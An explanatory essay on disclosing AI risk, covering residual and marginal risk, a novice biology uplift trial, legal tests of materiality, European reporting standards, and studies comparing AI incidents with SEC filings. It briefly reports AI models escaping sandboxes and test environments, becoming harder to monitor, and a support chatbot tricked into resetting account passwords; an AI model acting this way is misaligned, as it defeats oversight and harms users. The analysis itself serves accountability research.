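Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The Astra test can't measure it because the researchers deliberately left the safeguards off. They think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Testing without safeguards is still useful because it gives an idea of how much they have to stop and what could happen if they failed.

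Some invented numbers for the dosing chatbot show the difference. If the model gets a child's dose wrong in one answer in 1,000, and a filter catches 95% of the mistakes, one wrong dose reaches a parent in every 20,000 answers. If parents ask a million such questions a year, they will get 50 wrong doses, and how many children fall ill depends on how many parents check the label. "One in 1,000", "one in 20,000" and "50 a year" all describe the same chatbot, so a reader who sees only one of them could be alarmed or reassured without good reason.

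Residual risk can also rise while the safeguards stay the same. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment, could become less reliable as models get better at escaping. AISI also warns that monitoring could become less reliable as models become harder to oversee. A statement about residual risk therefore needs a date, a list of the safeguards it assumes and some evidence that they work.

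ISO/IEC Guide 51 holds that every product leaves some residual risk, and that a safe product is one whose risk has been reduced to a tolerable level. It defines that level by "the current values of society", which is a different standard from the developer's own view of what is tolerable. When a report calls the remaining risk acceptable, it should state who accepted it, because the parents of those 50 children probably had no part in the decision.

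### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. It matters most for misuse, since someone who wants to do harm can also turn to textbooks, search engines and other people. If they could do as much harm without the model, its marginal risk is zero, even if its answers look alarming.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, and their results are the baseline for how far novices get without AI.

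Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). Leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so anyone going by test scores would have expected a different result. In the laboratory, participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

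Only nine people finished in total, so the result is weak evidence that the models added nothing. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The result is therefore consistent both with models that seriously hinder novices and with models that more than double their chances of success.

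Other results in the trial suggest a small benefit. The group with the models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But they designed that analysis after the trial, and the estimate's range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Their conclusion that the models brought a modest benefit, without substantially raising completion, seems about right.

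Even a much larger trial with a clear null result wouldn't settle how large the risk is. The models in this trial were well behind the frontier by the end of 2026. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and the trial measured their average performance, whereas a catastrophe might need only one unusually able and determined person. Someone with years of laboratory experience might get more out of a model, because they would know what to ask and which answers to distrust. Where the worst outcome is an epidemic, an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect could still matter a great deal.

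The trial could also make the danger look greater than it is. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to find or build. They were making a harmless stand-in, and an attacker would have to do much more to release a dangerous virus. The 5% or 6% who succeeded therefore don't represent the share of novices who could carry out an attack. To estimate the risk from the trial's results, an analyst would need to know how many people want to carry out an attack, how many could get the equipment and materials, how often someone would stop them, and how many people would fall ill if nobody did.

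As with the dosing chatbot, the answer depends on what "without it" means. Hong and colleagues compared the models with an internet from which they had blocked AI. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with its competitors' models, which are just as available to an attacker. If five companies had equally helpful models and each compared its own with the other four, each would find that its model adds almost nothing and report a marginal risk close to zero. All five reports would be accurate, even though an attacker could be far better off than if none of the models existed. A developer that measures marginal risk against its rivals' models should therefore also give the figure for a world without any of them.

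## What makes a matter material, and to whom

A developer that estimated the risk from every fault in every model would have far too much to publish, so someone has to decide what to leave out. In formal company reporting, materiality is the rule for deciding. A company must report whatever is material and can normally leave out the rest.

Whether a matter is material depends on who will use the report. Partnership on AI describes information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could influence the decisions of a report's main users. Those users are investors, lenders and other creditors for a financial report, and governments, academics and civil society groups for a report on social effects. A developer that calls a fault in the dosing chatbot "immaterial" may only be telling investors that the fault won't affect profits, but a parent could easily take the word to mean that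 the fault isn't dangerous.

### The investor test

The American test for materiality came out of a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and then proposed to absorb the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and the shareholders approved it. One shareholder, Northway, sued because the statement left out facts about National's control over TSC and about how good the terms were. An appeals court agreed that some of these facts were material, because it treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

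In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. Nobody has to prove that the shareholder would have voted differently, but it must be substantially likely that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The Court thought that asking only whether a fact "might" matter set the bar too low. If companies could face heavy damages for any small omission, they might protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

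In the case itself, the joint statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose National's 34% stake and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees. With those facts in the total mix, a shareholder could already see that National had influence, so the justices refused to treat the missing fact as obviously material. They added that leaving out the stake and the five directors would unquestionably have been misleading.

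The same reasoning could apply to injuries. Suppose a developer has already told investors that its chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses, that children have been hurt and that families are suing. News of one more injured child would add very little to what investors know, however bad the injury was. News of the first injury might add a lot, and so might evidence that the true number is in the thousands.

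The 1976 test worked well enough for settled facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court extended it to the buying and selling of shares, and had to apply it to a merger that might never have happened. Basic's officers began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. The company then publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

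For an uncertain event such as a merger under negotiation, the justices weighed the probability that it would happen against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". They rejected Basic's argument that merger talks aren't material until the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure. They agreed with an earlier judge that being bought out is the most important event in a small corporation's life, since it means "its death", and so can become material at an earlier stage than a lesser deal would. They gave no threshold in percentages or dollars, and quoted with approval an advisory committee's view that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula.

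This weighing closely resembles the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, except that in *Basic* the size of an event is its importance to the company that issued the shares, not the severity of the harm to whoever suffers it.

The US Supreme Court applied the test to merger talks and expressly left aside other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, so a lawyer who applies it to a future AI disaster is arguing by analogy. The analogy is a natural one, since the justices had borrowed the test from a case about a mining company's ore discovery. They also treated a company's duty to disclose a fact as separate from whether the fact is material, so a fact can matter a great deal to investors before any rule requires the company to announce it.

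Materiality also depends on timing. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, tells jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission. A developer that left out a danger that looked remote in March hasn't necessarily misled anyone just because an accident follows in June.

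### The impact test

Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), by contrast, large companies must report their significant effects on people and the environment even if those effects will never cost the companies anything. The rules also cover certain foreign companies with substantial sales in the EU, which could include American AI developers.

The standards ask companies to judge how severe a harmful effect is by three characteristics, which van der Lugt, Andérez and MacFarland, analysts and an editor at the financial data company S&P Global, list as scale, scope and "irremediable character". With the dosing chatbot, they would work roughly like this:

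- Scale is how grave the harm is. Liver damage is graver than a rash.
- Scope is how widespread it is, for example whether the chatbot has injured one child or several hundred.
- Irremediable character is how hard the harm is to put right. The developer can repay a parent's lost wages, but it can't give a child back a healthy liver.

If a harm has already happened, its materiality depends on severity alone. If it hasn't, the company combines severity with likelihood, as Ciferi's *ESRS IRO assessment guide* explains.

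The original 2023 standards make an exception for human rights, where the severity of a possible impact takes precedence over its likelihood. A developer might face two such problems. There is a 1% chance that a police force abroad will use its model to identify and jail 50 journalists, and it is nearly certain that 10,000 customers will have their chats stored for a week longer than the company promised. Ranked by the expected number of people affected, the storage problem would come first, with about 10,000 people against 0.5. Under the severity rule, the risk to the journalists comes first, and the company can't leave it out merely because it is unlikely.

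That seems right for jailed journalists, but the rule is harder to apply to the most extreme dangers in AI because it doesn't specify how unlikely an impact has to be before a company may leave it out. Almost any scenario in which a model kills millions of people would outrank every ordinary injury on severity, even with hardly any evidence behind it. A company that took the rule literally would need a separate standard of plausibility to keep its report from filling up with poorly supported scenarios.

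### The revised European standards

The EU has just rewritten these standards, after critics complained that the 2023 set was unclear and required too many datapoints (individual facts and figures that a company has to report). EFRAG, a nonprofit that advises the European Commission on reporting, proposed a shorter version in December 2025, and the Commission adopted a modified text in July 2026. The text enters into force on 10 November 2026, according to *Revised ESRS become law*, a notice from XBRL, a nonprofit that develops digital reporting standards. Companies must use it for financial years that begin in 2027 or later.

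The accounting firm EY reports in *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* that the new standards keep the impact test, so companies still report on their effects on others as well as effects on the company itself. The last round of changes also seems to have left the severity criteria and the human rights rule unchanged. *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS (3 July 2026) vs EFRAG*, a comparison by Belgium's institute of company auditors, IBR-IRE, covers thirteen points of practical importance on which the Commission's text differs from EFRAG's advice or needs care, and neither is among them.

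How companies apply the filter has changed. EFRAG proposed telling companies that they were "not required to" report information that isn't material. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) instead says they "shall not" report it, except in certain defined circumstances. This bans the kind of trivial disclosure that the American justices worried about fifty years earlier.

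Companies also now work from the top down, as Mondaq's *European Commission Adopts Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* describes. They start from their business model and strategy, look for areas where significant effects are likely, and examine a particular effect only when its importance isn't evident. A company that sells medical chatbots would see at once that wrong doses matter. It might not see that a chatbot tends to treat customers with certain names as likely addicts, because noticing this would require comparing thousands of answers. IBR-IRE expects reviewers to check whether companies have looked properly at these less obvious topics. The check is needed because a manager who never looked could truthfully report finding nothing.

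Other changes narrow what outsiders will learn. In the standard on a company's own workforce, incidents of discrimination and human rights abuse count only if they are substantiated and verified. If a warehouse worker complains that scheduling software gives women the worst shifts, the complaint alone won't appear in the figures. A company may also omit information that could seriously damage its commercial position, although it must state that it has used the exemption and reconsider it every year. Both changes have a fair purpose, since false accusations and leaked trade secrets do harm, but they leave more to the judgement of the company whose conduct is in question.

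A developer would still have to work out how to report most AI harms, because the standards mainly deal with older subjects such as climate change and working conditions. EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS ESRS 1* (2026), the general standard, lets a company write its own disclosures and draw on outside frameworks. The company must base its measurements on reasonable and verifiable assumptions and give enough context for readers to understand them. A figure for wrong doses per million answers could meet those conditions if the developer explained how it counted them.

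### Double materiality

The European standards use double materiality, which requires a company to report a matter if it passes either the financial test or the impact test. The matter need not pass both, as the name leads some people to think. According to *Double Materiality*, a primer from Canada's Smith School of Business, three Chinese stock exchanges also adopted double materiality in 2024, while the international standards from the IFRS use only the financial test.

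The two tests sort AI matters into four groups. These examples are invented.

| | Material to investors | Not material to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Material for its effects on others | The dosing chatbot injures hundreds of children, and pharmacies cancel contracts worth a third of the developer's revenue | The chatbot adds about 20 liver injuries a year to the usual 100, and no family can prove that its child was one of the 20 |
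| Not material for its effects on others | The developer has promised to pay $60 billion for computing power over five years, whether or not it finds enough customers | The chatbot sometimes gives a shop's old opening hours |

A company that uses only the financial test reports the items in the left-hand column, and one that uses only the impact test reports those in the top row. A company that uses double materiality reports everything except the opening hours.

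The compute contract belongs in its box only because the entry is limited to the payments. If demand for its models falls, the developer could owe more than it earns, which shareholders need to know but patients don't. The data centre that supplies the computing power may also use a lot of electricity and water, and its neighbours could have good reason to object. That would be a separate matter with its own impact assessment, so a company has to split some deals in two before it can classify them.

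Matters can also move between the boxes. If a researcher recovers the missing chat logs, the 20 families can prove their cases, and the injuries become a problem for the developer as well as for the families. A new law can have the same effect without any new facts. The Smith School of Business gives the example of a looming regulation that threatens a company's business model, which investors would expect to hear about. A company that decides something isn't material should therefore date that decision and review it every year.

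### Is the financial test enough?

People who favour investor-focused disclosure can accept that table and still argue that the top right-hand box is nearly empty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a company's product hurts people, the company pays for it in lawsuits, fines and lost customers.
2. If the harm is serious, those costs are large enough to matter to a reasonable investor.
3. Companies must tell investors about costs of that size, so their filings will show the serious harms.

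There are good reasons to think that a test of what matters to investors also catches most harm to other people. Investors have money at stake and can afford to hire people to investigate. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them as well as to report them. Partnership on AI notes that effects on people often affect a company's finances, and found that many financial reports did mention effects on people and society. If that is right, a second test for harm to people would add expense and mostly find the same things.

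The first premise often holds for an injury like the girl's, where a family knows what happened and has the chat to prove it. It fails when a harm has no claimant, as with the 20 extra liver injuries in the table. The customer the chatbot treated as an addict may never find out that other people got a helpful answer. Ten million users who each lose a minute have no reason to sue. When a man uses a model to threaten his former wife, she is likely to bring any claim against him, and the developer may pay nothing.

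Lost customers are a weak substitute for lawsuits because the people who pay the developer are often not the people who get hurt. For example, a pharmacy company that doesn't hear about injured children has no reason to cancel.

Supporters can answer that governments should make sure someone is able to sue. A state, for example, could sue on behalf of the public when statistics show a harm but no individual can prove they suffered it. American states brought similar suits against the tobacco companies, and the 1998 settlement was large enough to interest investors, but it came 34 years after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Better liability law would make the first premise truer over time, but a report has to describe the harms that exist under current law.

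The second premise depends on the size of the company. Suppose a faulty update injures 100 children before the developer withdraws it, and the developer pays each family $2 million, or $200 million in total. For a start-up worth $2 billion, that is a tenth of the company's value, and no sensible investor would ignore it. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, it is about 0.013%, less than the share price might move in a minute of quiet trading. The children are hurt just as badly in both cases, but under the weighing in *Basic*, an event's magnitude depends on the rest of the company's activity. The larger the developer, the more harm a single event can do before it becomes material to investors.

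The test has no fixed percentage, so an amount that is small relative to the company can still be material. An investor in the larger company might care about the $200 million if the injuries showed that its safeguards didn't work, or if legislators were likely to respond with a ban. Those would be good reasons to disclose, but they concern the company's future earnings, and they would disappear if the developer had already fixed the fault and nobody in government was interested.

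Even when the first two premises hold, the third is too strong. Investors need to know the financial cost. "We may face substantial claims over medical advice" could be an adequate warning to them, but it doesn't show whether the claims concern three children or three thousand, or how many recovered. Whether real filings give more detail than this is an empirical question, but Partnership on AI's finding that 84% of companies covered legal risk and only 32% covered effects on the workforce is one reason to doubt it.

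### Losses that stop at the share price

Even if every victim sued and won, a company that caused one of the largest harms might owe more than it could pay. Shareholders have limited liability, so they could lose everything they invested but would not have to cover the rest from their other assets. Lenders would lose some of their money, and victims would go partly unpaid.

Take a developer worth $1.5 trillion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size, is

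0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion.

The shareholders can lose at most the $1.5 trillion that their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most

0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion.

Shareholders bear at most 30% of the expected harm, and other people bear the remaining $3.5 billion or more. In general, if *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *V* the value of the company, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, while the shareholders' expected loss is at most *p* times the smaller of *H* and *V*. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore less than the expected harm whenever *H* exceeds *V*.

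| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to the world, at a 0.1% chance | Most that shareholders can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

The last column shows the maximum, and the real figure would probably be lower. If courts made the developer pay in only one out of five such disasters, the shareholders' expected loss would fall to $300 million. The maximum is also lower for a smaller company. If a company worth $50 billion released an equally dangerous model, its shareholders' expected loss would be at most $50 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

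The cap can change what a company decides. Suppose the $1.5 trillion developer could eliminate the danger with a safeguard that costs $2 billion. The safeguard would be worthwhile for the world because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but shareholders would be spending $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A board that considered only the share price would reject it, even if the board calculated everything correctly.

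The effect on disclosure is less dramatic. A 0.1% chance of losing the entire company might well be material, for much the same reason that a possible merger can be material to a small firm even when talks are at an early stage. The developer might therefore mention the danger, as Anthropic did with existential risk in its prospectus. But once a disaster is bad enough to make the shares worthless, an investor has no financial reason to ask how much worse it could get. She loses the same amount in a $5 trillion disaster as in a $50 trillion one, although the second does ten times as much harm.

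Most shareholders own shares in more than one company, which strengthens the case for the financial test. A pension fund with shares in thousands of firms would lose money throughout its portfolio in a $5 trillion disaster, so its financial interest extends far beyond its stake in the developer, and the figures in the table are too low for such a fund. This wider interest helps less with the legal test, because the Ninth Circuit instruction concerns an investor who is deciding whether to buy or sell "that security", and selling the developer's shares would not protect the fund's other holdings from the developer's model.

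Voting may be different. The 1976 case was about a shareholder vote, and a fund that had to vote on a safety proposal could reasonably want to know how an accident would affect everything else it owned. It is unclear how far a court would accept that reasoning. The reasoning also covers only losses that affect some company's share price, so it excludes most of what a family loses when a child falls ill.

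### What the investor test does better

The impact test is still hard to use, and the financial test has advantages over it. One is that investors can enforce it by suing. The US Supreme Court has called investors' right to sue over misleading statements an essential tool for enforcing the securities laws, and in *Basic* it made such lawsuits much more practical. Normally, each former shareholder would have had to prove that they had relied on the company's denials. The Court allowed judges to presume this reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects public information and that anyone who trades relies on the price. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but thousands of people can now bring a single case.

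A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to check every sentence of a securities filing. Affected people have no equally well-established way to sue over what an impact report leaves out. The girl's family might win damages for her injury, but they didn't buy or sell shares, so they have no claim as investors if the company left the injury out of its filing. This is a strong argument for enforcing impact reports better but a weak one for relying on the investor test, because stricter enforcement of that test would only produce more accurate accounts of what investors stand to lose.

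The investor test is also bounded, because its imagined reader has one main interest, the return on her money. This gives a company some basis for deciding what she would want to know. Readers of an impact report might care about children's health, water use or stereotypes, and a company that tried to satisfy all of them would never finish. The European Commission has partly met this objection by clarifying that companies aren't expected to meet the needs of each individual user. Together with the ban on immaterial information, this should keep reports to a readable length, but it may also exclude information that a small group of affected people badly needs.

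The charge of vagueness is better supported. Van der Lugt and colleagues drew on S&P Global's 2024 assessment of 6,793 companies. Of these, 4,592 named the issues that mattered most to their own value, but only 1,902 named the issues through which they most affected others. Of those 1,902, 46% had metrics for these effects. In North America the figure was 28%.

Many of the metrics that companies have may not measure harm. A group of 869 companies that reported using metrics had output metrics for 90% of the important effects they had identified, but impact metrics for only 59%. For the dosing chatbot, an output metric might be the number of answers its filter blocked, while an impact metric would be the number of children who fell ill. The number of blocked answers is much easier to collect because the developer already has it.

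These figures show that companies find effects on others hard to measure or haven't tried very hard, not that measuring is impossible. The gap between Latin America, where 67% of companies had such metrics, and North America suggests that effort and expectations partly explain why many companies lack them, though companies in the two regions may also differ in other ways. The investor test isn't precise either. In 1976 the US Supreme Court wrote that applying it takes "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer. It seems firmer today partly because judges have had half a century of cases to work out what it means.

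The last objection is cost. EFRAG estimated that its simplified standards would save the companies they cover €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or 34% of what they would otherwise have spent on reporting. That implies reporting would cost them about €7 billion instead of about €11 billion, but the estimate was for EFRAG's own draft, which the European Commission then changed. Nobody has a comparable figure for the benefits, which EFRAG assessed mainly in words because they were too hard to quantify.

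The cost of European reporting also covers much more than a report on AI would need. The reporting spans subjects from greenhouse gases to microplastics, across companies in every industry. A developer that applied an impact test only to its models would have far fewer subjects to cover, and it already pays for much of the testing. It would mostly have to add an investigation of what happened to people after the release, which system cards tend to lack.

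## Whether disclosure to investors captures harm to others

The argument for investor-focused disclosure implies that if a company's product seriously hurts people, its filings will show it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI in *Whose Risks Count?* by comparing recorded AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In half the cases, the company didn't mention that type of harm before the incident or in its next filing.

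### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues took their incidents from three public databases, which depend heavily on news coverage. After merging duplicates and removing news stories in which no harm had occurred, they had 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved, including annual reports, quarterly reports and the shorter notices that companies file between them.

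The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if the company's risk factors mentioned the same type of harm from AI, or if the company reported the incident itself. They classified harms using the 24 risk types in MIT's AI Risk Repository, such as privacy, fraud and discrimination. They matched by type because no company can predict that a particular chatbot will insult a particular student, so a search for the event itself would have found almost nothing.

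Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC. Of those, 1,901 had filings from both before and after the incident, and each of the 1,901 had one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Company disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company disclosed it afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
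| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |

Allmendinger and colleagues say that companies "never disclosed" the risk types of the missed incidents, which is slightly too strong. They checked only the filings in force when the harm began and the next one, so an incident would still count as missed if the company added the risk two years later.

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how incidents are matched to disclosed risks. In the first, a graduate student asked Google's chatbot Gemini about the problems of ageing adults, and it called him a burden on society and asked him to die. He said it scared him for more than a day. Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", so the incident counts as covered. In the second, changes to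 Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. Alphabet had not disclosed this type of risk and didn't add it in its next report, so the incident counts as missed. The January report did warn that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but that phrase is too vague to identify a particular harm.

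Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and every passage about AI, and a human coder checked 100 of each. Their agreement was around 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is reassuring, but 100 is a small share of several thousand passages, and the models that did the further checks were also versions of Claude, so they could make the same mistakes.

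The sample is a bigger concern. Reporters write more about large, English-speaking companies, and five of them account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample also excludes private companies, although OpenAI was involved in more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The 50% figure therefore mostly describes a few very large listed companies.

### The harms that companies leave out

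Companies disclosed some harms much more often than others. Allmendinger and colleagues classify false information, unreliable performance, and attacks on the AI system itself as system failures. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of these incidents. The researchers classify damage to the information ecosystem, mass disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power as social system harms. Companies disclosed the risk type for only 2% of those incidents (4 of 169).

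If the pharmacy chatbot gave a parent the wrong dose, that would be a system failure, because false information would have misled the parent. The developer would be more likely than the pharmacy company to have warned its investors about it, since companies had given prior warning of 58% of incidents when they provided the AI system, but 24% when they only deployed somebody else's.

The gap between system failures and social system harms may partly reflect how many risks each company lists. A company that lists a dozen AI risks will cover many of its incidents by chance, and companies with long lists may have had more system failures. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues took each company's incidents within a year and randomly shuffled the risk types among them 1,000 times. The overall share of incidents with a prior warning stayed at 45%. But if companies had issued warnings without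 regard to the kind of harm, they would have warned of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. Long lists therefore explain much of the high rate of warnings for system failures, but not why companies so rarely warned of social system harms.

The gap also exists within individual companies. Alphabet had warned of 66% of its system failures and Microsoft of 60%, but neither had warned of any of its social system harms.

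The size of the gap depends partly on how closely a disclosure has to match an incident. The repository sorts its 24 types into seven broader domains, and Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with those. They also tried counting an incident as disclosed if the company had mentioned any harm from AI.

| Share of incidents missed | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
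| Matching on seven domains | 33% | 58% |
| Counting any mention of harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

The looser matches are too generous, since a company that warned of inaccurate chatbot answers would get credit for disclosing damage to a country's press. Still, the 2% figure relies on fairly fine categories, although companies missed social harms more often at every level of matching.

Company size also seems to matter, as the investor test would predict. In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident contained no passage about harm from AI. Amazon had previously disclosed the type of risk involved in only 8 of 150 incidents. The most likely reason is that no single accident is large compared with Amazon's total business. But Allmendinger and colleagues searched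 only for passages that mention AI, so they wouldn't have counted a general warning about warehouse injuries. For some of the incidents counted as undisclosed, companies may have warned of the harm without mentioning AI.

### A falling share of missed incidents

Companies' record has improved, from missing 68% of incidents in 2022 to missing 26% in the first half of 2026. The improvement was greatest for what Allmendinger and colleagues call representational harms, such as discrimination or toxic content that affects a group of people. Companies missed 85% of these before 2024 and 3% since. Supporters of the investor test can fairly point out that the SEC adopted no special disclosure rules for AI in those years, so investors' interests were apparently enough to get companies to include discrimination in their filings.

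However, the number of missed incidents hardly changed, at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. The share missed fell because the number of disclosed incidents grew from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Disclosure of social system harms did not improve, and companies have failed to disclose 96% of them since 2024.

Companies' own incidents also seldom prompted them to disclose new AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, while 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Lawyers seem to have added AI risks because everyone had started talking about AI. Research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found a similar pattern in cybersecurity. Companies' warnings were associated with later breaches until the SEC issued guidance in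 2011. After that, companies warned about cyberattacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the association weakened.

### What a warning tells the reader

Some warnings describe harm to people plainly. In 2021, Tesla told investors that its vehicles had been involved in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury" and would be again. It had disclosed the risk type before 93% of its incidents.

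Tesla is unusual, though. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 94 of the covered incidents and found a specific warning about the same kind of system or use in 46, of which 26 were at Tesla. In another 43 the company had only a general sentence about its AI, and in 5 the passage didn't describe the harm at all. Alphabet had given a specific warning for 5 of 27 incidents. A developer with one sentence about "inaccuracies" would get credit for covering the chatbot's wrong doses whether they had hurt one child or 300.

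In 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type the company disclosed at some point, its warnings described harm only to the company itself.

Companies rarely change the wording of their warnings after a real incident. After 45% of the covered incidents, the company left its warning as it was, and after another 44% it made changes that added nothing about the risk. It revised the passage to mention the technology, product or harm involved in fewer than 3% of cases. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

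In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into resetting Instagram passwords and took over accounts, including a former Obama White House account. In its annual report that January, Meta had warned that its AI projects "may introduce" security weaknesses. Thirteen days after the hack began, Meta filed a quarterly report that changed this to "have introduced" and added a mention of AI agents, but did not acknowledge what had happened to its users.

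Lawyers have reason to care about the change of tense, because the SEC has settled charges against several companies, including Facebook, that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Allmendinger and colleagues note that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under the anti-fraud rule they normally use, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. In *Basic*, shareholders had false denials to sue over. Investors' right to sue is therefore a better check on what companies write than on what they leave out, and it gives a cautious lawyer some reason to prefer a vague sentence to a precise one.

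Financial filings can contain better information about harm when the law specifically requires it. US mine operators must include their safety records in these filings, and Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries fell after this requirement began. This supports using investors' documents to publish facts about harm, although in this case lawmakers specified what to report instead of leaving each company to decide what was material.

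### Looking beyond the filings

Earlier work on American filings had suggested that companies focus on risks to themselves. *Are companies taking AI risks seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) studied 10-Ks, the annual reports that US-listed companies must file. According to *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), the 2025 paper found that companies increasingly disclosed AI risks but wrote mainly about legal and competitive ones.

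Counts of companies that disclose AI risks can mislead. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, as Allmendinger and colleagues report. A company can be counted in that 72% for disclosing that a rival may use AI better, without mentioning anyone its own systems might hurt.

Saeri and colleagues looked at a wider range of documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They gathered an annual report from each company, along with other documents in which the companies discussed AI risks or how they govern AI. They used the same 24 risk types and counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

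Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Companies most often acknowledged discrimination, AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. They mostly ignored several of the risks that experts in a companion survey judged most severe.

Some omissions are harmless. A mining company that barely uses AI, for example, may have little to acknowledge. Of the largest 100 companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, and their omissions are harder to excuse. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people who build or use it.

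The study covered only 13 companies, so one more acknowledgement would move either figure by about 8 percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither had listed its shares. Saeri and colleagues gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the run of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. A repeat of the study might well find more than two companies discussing misalignment.

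None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or destroy people's shared sense of reality. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies almost never mention these harms in SEC filings either. The legal test for those filings is what a reasonable investor would want to know, which gives companies a reason to leave the harms out. But that test doesn't apply to AI policies or company websites, so it can't be the whole explanation if companies leave out the same harms there.

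Companies are more willing to describe their safeguards. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely connected these measures to specific risks. A reader might learn that a company has an AI ethics committee but not what the committee is supposed to prevent.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic went public too late to be in either study, but its prospectus shows what a leading developer writes when it has to address investors.

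The text went through several versions. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC. In September, Reuters saw a later draft with about 80 pages of risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, and the public filing of 26 October had 93. Both included the warning about existential risk. Anthropic must have amended the October filing before it sold any shares, because The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* cites revenue figures from the filing that run to 31 October, five days after the public filing. That report covers the company's finances and doesn't mention changes to the passages on harm, though the final prospectus may word some of them differently.

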